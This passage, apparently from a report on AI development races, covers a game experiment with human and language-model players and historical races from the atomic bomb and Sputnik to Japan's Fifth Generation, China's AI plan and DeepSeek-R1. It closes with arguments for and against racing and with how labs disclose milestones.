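Players had a strong incentive to choose unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would win outright and, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, could expect about 103 points. But if both always chose unsafe development, each could expect only about 27.

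The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. They had registered in advance a prediction that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The prediction failed, with average rates of 56.4 and 55.8 percent. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict unsafe choices.

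In the 10 percent group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, the rate was 64.0 percent. The difference from the other groups is hard to interpret because 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other traits.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the relationship was in the opposite direction. The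 evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

A stronger pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. This result was also exploratory and doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, but it is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each team cuts its precautions in response to the others. Unlike in an AI race, a setback harmed only the winner, so the experiment can't test how people treat a danger they share with their rivals.

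*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so 22 and 33 percent of the time. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human rate of 56 percent. People varied much more than the copies of any one model. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

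The models didn't respond consistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. After the researchers told it that its company's executive liked taking risks, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

Some language models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model that can't tell whether it is ahead could still make unsafe choices as often as people do on average.

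## The atomic bomb and Sputnik

The models of dangerous races assume that each team knows either its rivals' progress or the range of possibilities. In the races to build the atomic bomb and reach space, governments often knew neither. They spent huge sums acting on guesses about what a rival had done or was about to do, and some of the most expensive guesses were wrong.

### The race against Germany

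In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, and published the result almost immediately. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each split releases enough neutrons to cause more than one further split. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), three physicists independently thought of such a reaction within about a week. A fourth, Leo Szilard, had kept the idea secret since 1933. He tried to keep the others quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements in the spring of 1939. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all went on to start atomic programmes.

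Major funding came much later. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after Szilard and Albert Einstein had written to him, but the United States spent only about $15 million on the work over the next three years. According to Ord, governments hesitated because nobody knew even roughly what a bomb would cost or whether it would take years or decades, and a government that spent too little would lose its money and have no weapon.

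A British committee codenamed MAUD reduced that uncertainty in the summer of 1941. It concluded, in findings reprinted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report*, that a plant costing £5 million ($20 million) could make a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium a day, enough for three bombs a month, with material for the first by the end of 1943. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits these findings with turning the American effort around, partly because Roosevelt and his science advisers trusted the British scientists. The head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy without showing it to his scientists, who learned of the results when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

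In September 1942 the US government put General Leslie Groves in charge of its atomic bomb program, the Manhattan Project, and gave it top priority. The project spent about $1.8 billion over three years, more than a hundred times what the government had spent on the bomb in the previous three. At its peak it employed 125,000 people and used 0.4 percent of the country's yearly output. Ord calculates that the $1.8 billion equaled only about nine days of American war spending.

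By the end of the war the American plants produced close to a kilogram of uranium a day, enough for one 64-kilogram bomb every two months, but they had cost more than 40 times the British estimate. The first bomb was also at least a year and a half late. A government weighing the odds like the investor in the earlier $10 billion example would have found the true price much harder to accept, so the underestimate may have helped to start the project.

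Fear of Germany also helped to start the atomic bomb project. The MAUD committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, which is useful in nuclear reactors. The committee thought heavy water was unlikely to help build a bomb soon, but it warned that its own design would probably occur to "any capable physicist". That design used fast neutrons, because a chain reaction with slow ones would blow the uranium apart too early. According to Ord, the evidence suggests that the German scientists never considered it.

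By then Germany was losing interest. Its scientists told Army Ordnance that a bomb was possible in principle but would take a long time and enormous resources. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* recounts that Army Ordnance kept the work at laboratory scale, while the German leadership spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed his doubts at a meeting arranged for the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Germany gave up on the bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. A small reactor project continued.

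The United States committed fully to the bomb three months after that meeting. About 99 percent of its wartime spending on the bomb therefore came after Germany, the rival it feared, had dropped out of the race. German scientists had seen the same milestone in 1938 and received government support earlier, but their government did not believe a bomb would be ready in time to matter.

The Allies could have learned sooner that there was no German bomb. Ord is surprised that they spied so little on the German programme, even though fear of it was a main reason for their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they appear to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues. Groves sent a mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out, and by late 1944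 it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

The project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, was one of the few to act on the news. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he had stayed until then because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He had also been shocked in March 1944, when he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, before Christmas and told the story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

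Several thousand other scientists stayed. By then the government had other reasons to finish the bomb, such as ending the war with Japan and impressing the Soviet Union, and it had already built most of the factories. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. A project funded because of a false belief can therefore keep its funding after people stop believing it.

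### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union learned of the Western programmes mainly from spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD findings, at about the time American scientists first heard of them. According to *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg), Soviet leaders had until then assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

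The physicist Georgy Flerov reached the same conclusion without any secret documents. While serving in the Red Army in 1942, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Szilard and others had kept those articles out of print to avoid helping an enemy. This hid their methods, but the missing articles revealed the project to a reader who knew the field well enough to expect them.

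Stalin responded cautiously, starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, for more support, according to documents published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Soviet leaders had good evidence that the Americans were ahead, but they were fighting for survival and did not know whether a bomb would work.

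The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets, and the United States could not use the weapon without revealing it. Within two weeks of the bombing, Stalin had created a special committee under Beria with almost unlimited powers. Soviet budgets from the period are hard to interpret, but the CIA estimated in 1950 that the Soviet atomic programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining.

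The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Most of that gap arose because the Soviet Union fully committed to its programme 35 months later than the United States did. After committing, the United States took 34 months to test a bomb and the Soviet Union took 48, which accounts for the other 14 months.

Spies helped to keep the second part of the lead short by passing on about 10,000 pages of technical material. This included the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives two reasons why the design was valuable. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, so the Soviet Union would have struggled to make a uranium bomb, but its poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. The design also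 came from two separate spies, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not a trick.

The Americans published some of the rest themselves. Within a week of Hiroshima they released the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had made the bomb. Groves wanted it to make clear to project staff what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The report described the main methods and the scale of the factories but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. Its first edition also contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of fission products that can shut a reactor down, which censors removed from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

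Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. Ord gives a common estimate of one to two years. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is a standard history, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received, though he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty. Nobody has a good way to test these judgements about what would have happened without spying. If it saved one to three years, the American lead would otherwise have lasted five to seven years, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and two-fifths.

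American officials had expected to stay ahead for longer. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. In January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. This resembles the race model in which the rivals' combined effort rises sharply when a follower catches up.

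### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a suitable radio receiver could hear it, so the launch could not stay secret. It surprised the American public much more than the US government. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites. In March 1957 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the government's joint intelligence forecast, said that the Soviet Union could launch one that year and would probably try to be first.

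The United States could probably have launched a satellite before Sputnik. In September 1956 an American army rocket reached nearly 1,100 kilometres, and it might have put a small satellite into orbit if its final stage had been live instead of a dummy. But President Eisenhower had assigned the satellite to a separate navy project, Vanguard, because he wanted a scientific satellite that would not delay military missiles. His officials also wanted other countries to accept that satellites could pass over their territory, since the United States planned to launch spy satellites. Four days after Sputnik, the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might have done them a good turn by setting that precedent.

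Newspapers and opposition politicians treated Sputnik as a military defeat. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. In November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed half a tonne and carried a dog, and in December the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite exploded on live television. The Soviet lead in satellites ended on 31 January 1958, when a US Army rocket launched Explorer 1, less than four months after Sputnik. The Soviet lead in heavy rockets lasted longer, because Soviet engineers had built a very large missile to carry their heavy warheads.

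The US created most of the new institutions after the gap had closed. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) with an initial $520 million. ARPA later funded much early AI research and the computer network that grew into the internet. Congress created the civilian space agency NASA in July, and in September it passed a law to spend about $1 billion on education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA's budget then grew for eight years. The figures below come from US government budget records.

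| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | $0.09 billion (NASA's predecessor) | 0.1% | Sputnik |
| 1961 | $0.74 billion | 0.9% | First human in space, and Kennedy's proposal of a moon landing |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.3% | |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% | Peak share |
| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% | First moon landing |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% | |

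NASA's spending rose about eightfold between 1958 and 1961, and eightfold again by 1966. In dollars, nearly nine-tenths of the increase came after 1961, the year the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit and President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing before the end of the decade. Sputnik led to NASA's creation, but it took another Soviet milestone and a new president to bring in most of the money. Most of Google's spending after ChatGPT also came well after the initial shock.

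### The missile gap

Sputnik also prompted the United States to race against Soviet missiles that did not exist. In November 1957 a committee of outside experts warned Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might have a significant force of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and recommended tens of billions of dollars in extra defence spending. The following year, intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets could have as many as 500 by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign.

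Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had not found large numbers of missiles. But the flights covered only part of the country, so they could not settle the question, and Eisenhower was unwilling to reveal them to defend himself. Khrushchev also kept secret how few missiles he had, so the mistaken belief in a gap persisted.

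Satellite photographs, which the United States began to collect in August 1960, resolved most of the doubt. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers that could fire at the United States at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that he saw no gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the production of missiles and submarines. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead was only one of the reasons for the buildup, but like the Manhattan Project, it continued after the evidence of a rival's lead was gone.

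Eisenhower rejected many of the committee's proposals and kept defence spending fairly stable despite the pressure, because he trusted his own information and worried about the cost. Belief in a rival's lead increased spending when the people who controlled the budget shared that belief or feared losing an election over it.

### How long strategic leads have lasted

The six lags come from a table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lists when different countries acquired each technology. The dates and lags are his, and the last column shows how some of the lags change under another reasonable definition of the finish.

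| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag | With a different finish line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | 9 months, counting the Soviet test of August 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | |
| Human launch | Soviet Union, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, counting only flights into orbit |
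| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Soviet Union ahead by 15 months, counting long-range test flights |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | |

The fusion entry looks inconsistent because its date and its lag refer to different tests. The 1953 Soviet bomb used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb followed in November 1955, which gives the 36-month lag. For missiles, even which country led depends on whether one counts the first test flight or the first weapon in service. AI has the same difficulty, since one lab may be the first to demonstrate a capability and another the first to sell it.

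The three short lags are all in rocketry, where both countries had large programmes under way before either finished. A follower that has already built its factories can respond to a milestone quickly. The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American fission bomb mostly because it waited for proof that such a bomb would work. Today's frontier labs resemble the rocket programmes because several already have the chips and staff to attempt whatever a rival has just shown to be possible.

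The table probably makes leads look shorter than they usually are, because it includes only races that both superpowers finished. It omits the race to land people on the moon, which the Soviet Union gave up after its large rocket failed in four test flights. No second country has landed people there, so there is no lag to report. The table also leaves out leads that rivals didn't know about. Bostrom's example is two encryption methods that academics published in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret, so no rival could respond to their lead.

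### From states to companies

The bomb and moon projects had a clear finish and no customers, unlike commercial AI. NASA's share of the budget began to fall three years before the first landing, once the agency had paid for most of the equipment. An AI lab that reaches a milestone can sell the result and start on the next one, so there is no obvious date at which its spending should fall. A lab can also learn from its sales that some of its beliefs are wrong. The Manhattan Project could spend for two years on a mistaken idea of its rival without any sign of the mistake in its accounts. A lab that misjudges what customers want will lose revenue, but it can't tell from its revenue whether it has misjudged a rival's unreleased model.

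A few officials could also change funding far faster than investors usually can. Roosevelt did not have to persuade a market that the bomb would pay for itself, and he could hide the cost from most of Congress. He was also fighting a war, which is probably the largest difference from AI. Ord warns that AI is not a weapon in itself and that the competition may involve companies more than national programmes, so he takes hints from the bomb's history without expecting AI to follow it closely. The evidence applies best to the narrower question of how people judge a rival they cannot see.

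A government "Manhattan Project" for AI would add less to total investment than the phrase suggests. At its peak the original project used 0.4 percent of American output, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. That is only about a sixth of what the four largest technology companies already plan to invest in 2026. The effect on the pace of AI would depend heavily on whether the government paid for additional chips and power stations or competed with the companies for the existing supply.

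## National AI programmes started in answer to a rival

Governments have also funded AI research in response to what another country had done with AI or announced it would do. The clearest early example began in 1981 with a Japanese plan for computers that did not yet exist.

### Japan's Fifth Generation plan

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers to observers from fifteen countries. The machines would understand speech, and many processors working at once would deduce answers from facts and rules that programmers supplied. MITI wanted a prototype within ten years that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical deductions a second, at least a thousand times as many as a typical workstation of the time.

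The Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and expected companies to match or double that, according to Creative Computing (1984). IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, more than thirty times the government's planned yearly average. Foreign governments still took the plan seriously because MITI had recently backed a successful programme in memory chips and because they thought the plan made commercial sense. In a 1983 television interview summarised in smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum said that Japan could not easily take customers from IBM, so it was aiming at AI, where IBM was not active. He thought the United States was clearly ahead but would have to move fast to keep its lead.

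American computer companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and Congress relaxed the competition rules for such joint research in 1984. In early 1983 the White House science office asked federal agencies how a successful Japanese machine would affect them, according to a declassified CIA document (1983). That October DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative to develop a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years.

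Japan was only part of the reason for DARPA's programme. The agency's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, opens with "critical problems in defense" and the chance to build on recent advances. DARPA was already funding AI research, so it would probably have spent some of the money anyway.

Japan's plan came at a convenient time for British researchers, who were facing a funding cut. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher 1987) describes how a British research council proposed in September 1981 to cut its microelectronics funding by 25 percent over five years. Two of its advisers decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme. The invitation to Tokyo came the same month, and the British delegation returned convinced that the Japanese were serious. In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that British support for fifth-generation technology was "rather fragmentary"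 and that he had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom (Hansard 1982).

The committee proposed a £350 million programme and asked the government to pay 90 percent. According to Hansard (1983), ministers were still undecided the following February. They eventually agreed to pay £200 million, although Margaret Thatcher's government had come to power promising to intervene less in industry.

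Keliher points out that Étienne Davignon, the European industry commissioner, conceived the European Community's programme, ESPRIT, in 1979. He was worried about a general technology gap with Japan and the United States. Alarm about the Fifth Generation did not inspire ESPRIT, although the programme often appears in lists of responses to Japan. That alarm may have helped it get funded, since governments approved the main programme only in 1984.

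| Programme | Public announcement or approval | Money | Role of Japan's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | October 1981 | About $450 million of public money planned, $400 million spent | |
| MCC (US companies) | 1982–83 | Fees from member companies | Main reason |
| Strategic Computing (US) | October 1983 | About $1 billion | One reason among several |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million planned, £200 million of it public | Main public reason, but researchers already wanted a programme |
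| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | About 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public | None at the start, perhaps some in winning approval |

Together, the American and British governments committed about $1.3 billion at 1983 exchange rates, more than three times what Japan's government spent. Some Americans were grateful for Japan's challenge. According to a paper on computing policy from the 1980s, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

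The feared machine never reached the market. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was ending without having met many of its goals (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Japan offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project had built working parallel computers and trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, but ordinary chips had improved so quickly that few customers needed specialised machines.

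The programmes started in response also fell short. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads at low speed, and the agency stopped the project at the end of the 1980s. Britain began to scale back Alvey in 1988. Keliher blames the large defence and telecommunications companies that had helped design the programme, because they steered the money towards their own short-term needs and became more dependent on the government. The extra funding did little to bring the promised machines closer, partly because all the programmes relied on similar ideas about how to build intelligent computers.

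### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On 20 July that year, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

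Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government gave some direct evidence for this in 2017, when they told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

But China had begun planning earlier. In July 2015 the State Council listed AI among eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" programme, which promoted the use of the internet throughout the economy. Four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match against Lee Sedol, so officials had probably started work on the plan before the match.

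The targets also suggest that the 2017 plan mostly extended the ambitions of the 2016 plan, which is less of a break than the phrase "Sputnik moment" implies. The 2016 plan aimed for an AI market worth about 100 billion yuan by 2018, and the 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. These targets require growth of 22 percent a year from 2018 to 2020 and 21 percent a year from 2020 to 2030, though the two plans may define the industry differently. AlphaGo more plausibly raised AI's political priority than changed the direction of policy. The White House had also published an AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act.

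The 2017 plan had no overall budget and left ministries and local governments to find the money. Tianjin announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund in 2018. Such announcements encouraged American claims that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Researchers at Georgetown University later estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. As with the Fifth Generation, a rival relying on headlines would have overestimated the effort.

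### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese model that most alarmed the United States came from a private company, DeepSeek, rather than a state programme. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its research. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked through problems step by step and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Anyone could download it. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was based on, cost only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips.

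R1 came four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a similar model. People were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up so soon and apparently so cheaply. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent as investors feared that labs would need fewer chips. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, so investors were reacting partly to old news that they noticed only after R1 came out.

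Companies kept up their spending. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June. The companies appear to have bet that if AI becomes cheaper to build and run, people will use so much more of it that total demand for chips rises.

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the fall. Some of the policies that people have linked to DeepSeek came too early to be responses to it.

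| Date in 2025 | American decision | Response to R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The Biden administration limits chip exports to most of the world | No, it came a week earlier |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres | No, builders were already at work on the first site in 2024 |
| 23 January | Trump orders a new AI action plan | Unlikely, since he had campaigned on replacing Biden's AI policy |
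| April | The government restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Possibly, since members of Congress had cited DeepSeek in asking for this |
| 23 July | The action plan, *Winning the Race*, encourages American companies to release open models | Probably in part |

Stargate was announced one day after R1's release, too soon to be a response to it, because several companies could not have arranged a $500 billion plan in a day. Stargate did prompt a response in France, where President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in February and described it as the French equivalent of Stargate. Within ten days of R1's release, India's technology minister announced that India would build its own large model, though the government had already approved the funding in 2024.

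After R1, the United States loosened chip export limits while starting a new national AI programme. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's worldwide export limits in May, allowed H20 sales to China again in July, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. In November it launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and government data in science, with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order refers to a race for "global technology dominance" but does not name any Chinese model. R1 gave politicians a strong argument for doing more, but it did not settle whether they should restrict chip sales to China or allow them.

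### The case for staying ahead

These programmes are all based on the assumption that a country gains something important by being ahead in AI. The best-known argument for that view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He accepts that a country behind in one or two military technologies, such as stealth, can make up for it with others, but he thinks superintelligence would improve all of them at once.

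His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If AI compressed a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace, the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq. That might be enough for a country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

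Aschenbrenner doesn't expect China to stay behind by default. He compares it to Google after ChatGPT's release, a powerful competitor that had not yet focused on the problem. China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks it could easily steal American algorithms unless labs improve their security.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer, because the leader can use part of it for precautions. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check its systems and still be ahead, while one with a two-month lead could not. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a similar result when teams can see each other's capabilities. Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail because either side could break it by rushing through the last stage, and each would fear that the other was about to.

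### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of this argument's premises but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive.

If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it succeeded. Each of the three ways the United States could avoid this has a problem. If China didn't realise what was at stake, the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. If the United States tried to hide its project, its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. If China held back because it thought it could win, the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spend on safety. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner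 wants is therefore the situation most likely to provoke an attack. Better security also raises the risk, because a rival that can't keep up by spying has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the developers kept control, a few officials or executives would hold power over their own country as well as its rivals.

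Their argument about war depends heavily on governments being well informed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, but think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

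Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both racing and both holding back are therefore Nash equilibria. In the two-lab example at the start, by contrast, being fast was the better choice whatever the other lab did.

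With these numbers, a country needs little trust to hold back. If p is the chance that its rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. But the result is sensitive to the payoffs. If being the only one to hold back were worth −20, because the rival could then dominate the world, p would have to be above 72 percent. If racing alone were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice even against a rival certain to hold back. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about these two payoffs, and nobody can measure them.

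Inspections could raise p. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look different enough from ordinary commercial AI for inspectors to recognise it. That seems doubtful for today's labs, which use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train new models. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to monitor.

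### Whether countries are racing at all

Most technologies don't produce races between countries in the sense used here, because a country can benefit greatly from an invention without being first. Electricity and the steam engine spread across borders, and countries gained by using them well. Katzke and Futerman think AI that merely matched human abilities might follow this pattern, with the advantage going to the country that used it most widely. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could advance too fast for anyone to catch up. A country that expects AI to spread gradually should worry less about a rival's latest model and more about whether its own companies and hospitals can use AI.

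In a 2025 post, Mateusz of Convergence Analysis, a research group, questions whether even a very large lead would be decisive. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still could not impose the governments it wanted. If AI made both superpowers stronger without letting either dominate, racing could leave them in a more dangerous version of the Cold War standoff. The comparison has limits, because the United States fought those wars under restraints it might drop if it feared for its survival.

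China's intentions are also in dispute. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Mateusz notes that a journalist criticised the commission for claiming, without citing evidence, that China was trying to do the same. In early 2025 Mateusz judged that the Chinese government mostly wanted useful applications of AI and treated it as one priority among many. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues similarly found that China did not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They also cite the H200 decision as evidence that the American government was not racing consistently either.

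A country's public behaviour is weak evidence about whether it has a secret programme, as the Manhattan Project showed. But an American crash programme could give China a reason to start its own, even if it had not planned one. In the trust dilemma, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too, and the rival's best response is then to race as well.

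## Why developers hide or announce a milestone

A country may misjudge a rival's AI programme because the rival wants it to. AI labs also choose how much to reveal each time they reach a milestone. A lab that announces one can raise money, hire researchers and win customers, but its rivals learn that the goal is reachable. If the lab says nothing, rivals may keep working on something else, but investors have no new reason to invest and nobody outside the lab can check whether the system is safe.

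Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its closest rival. Announcing a milestone would bring in enough money for the lab to reach the next one 3 months sooner. But the rival would copy the general approach, raise money too, and reach that next milestone 5 months sooner than it otherwise would. The lead would shrink to 10 months, so a lab that cared only about its lead would keep quiet. If the rival had already guessed most of the secret, the announcement might speed it up by only 1 month, and the lead would grow to 14 months. Secrecy protects a lead best when the milestone would surprise everyone, but announcing a surprising milestone also brings in the most money.

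Labs can also disclose a milestone partially. They can describe what a system did without letting anyone use it, sell access while keeping the methods secret, or show the system privately to a few investors, though any of them might tell others. Complete silence can also reveal a secret. Flerov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project after noticing that articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

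### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom separates several kinds of openness and first considers how they affect the speed of AI progress. Sharing code and ideas spreads existing methods faster, but companies may invest less in research if they can't keep the profits from it. Some would still invest, because the inventor has a head start while others copy the idea and may own something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if others copy the technique. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation. Bostrom thinks a single lab's decision to be more open would probably speed up AI, while a rule that made every lab more open could speed it up or slow it down.

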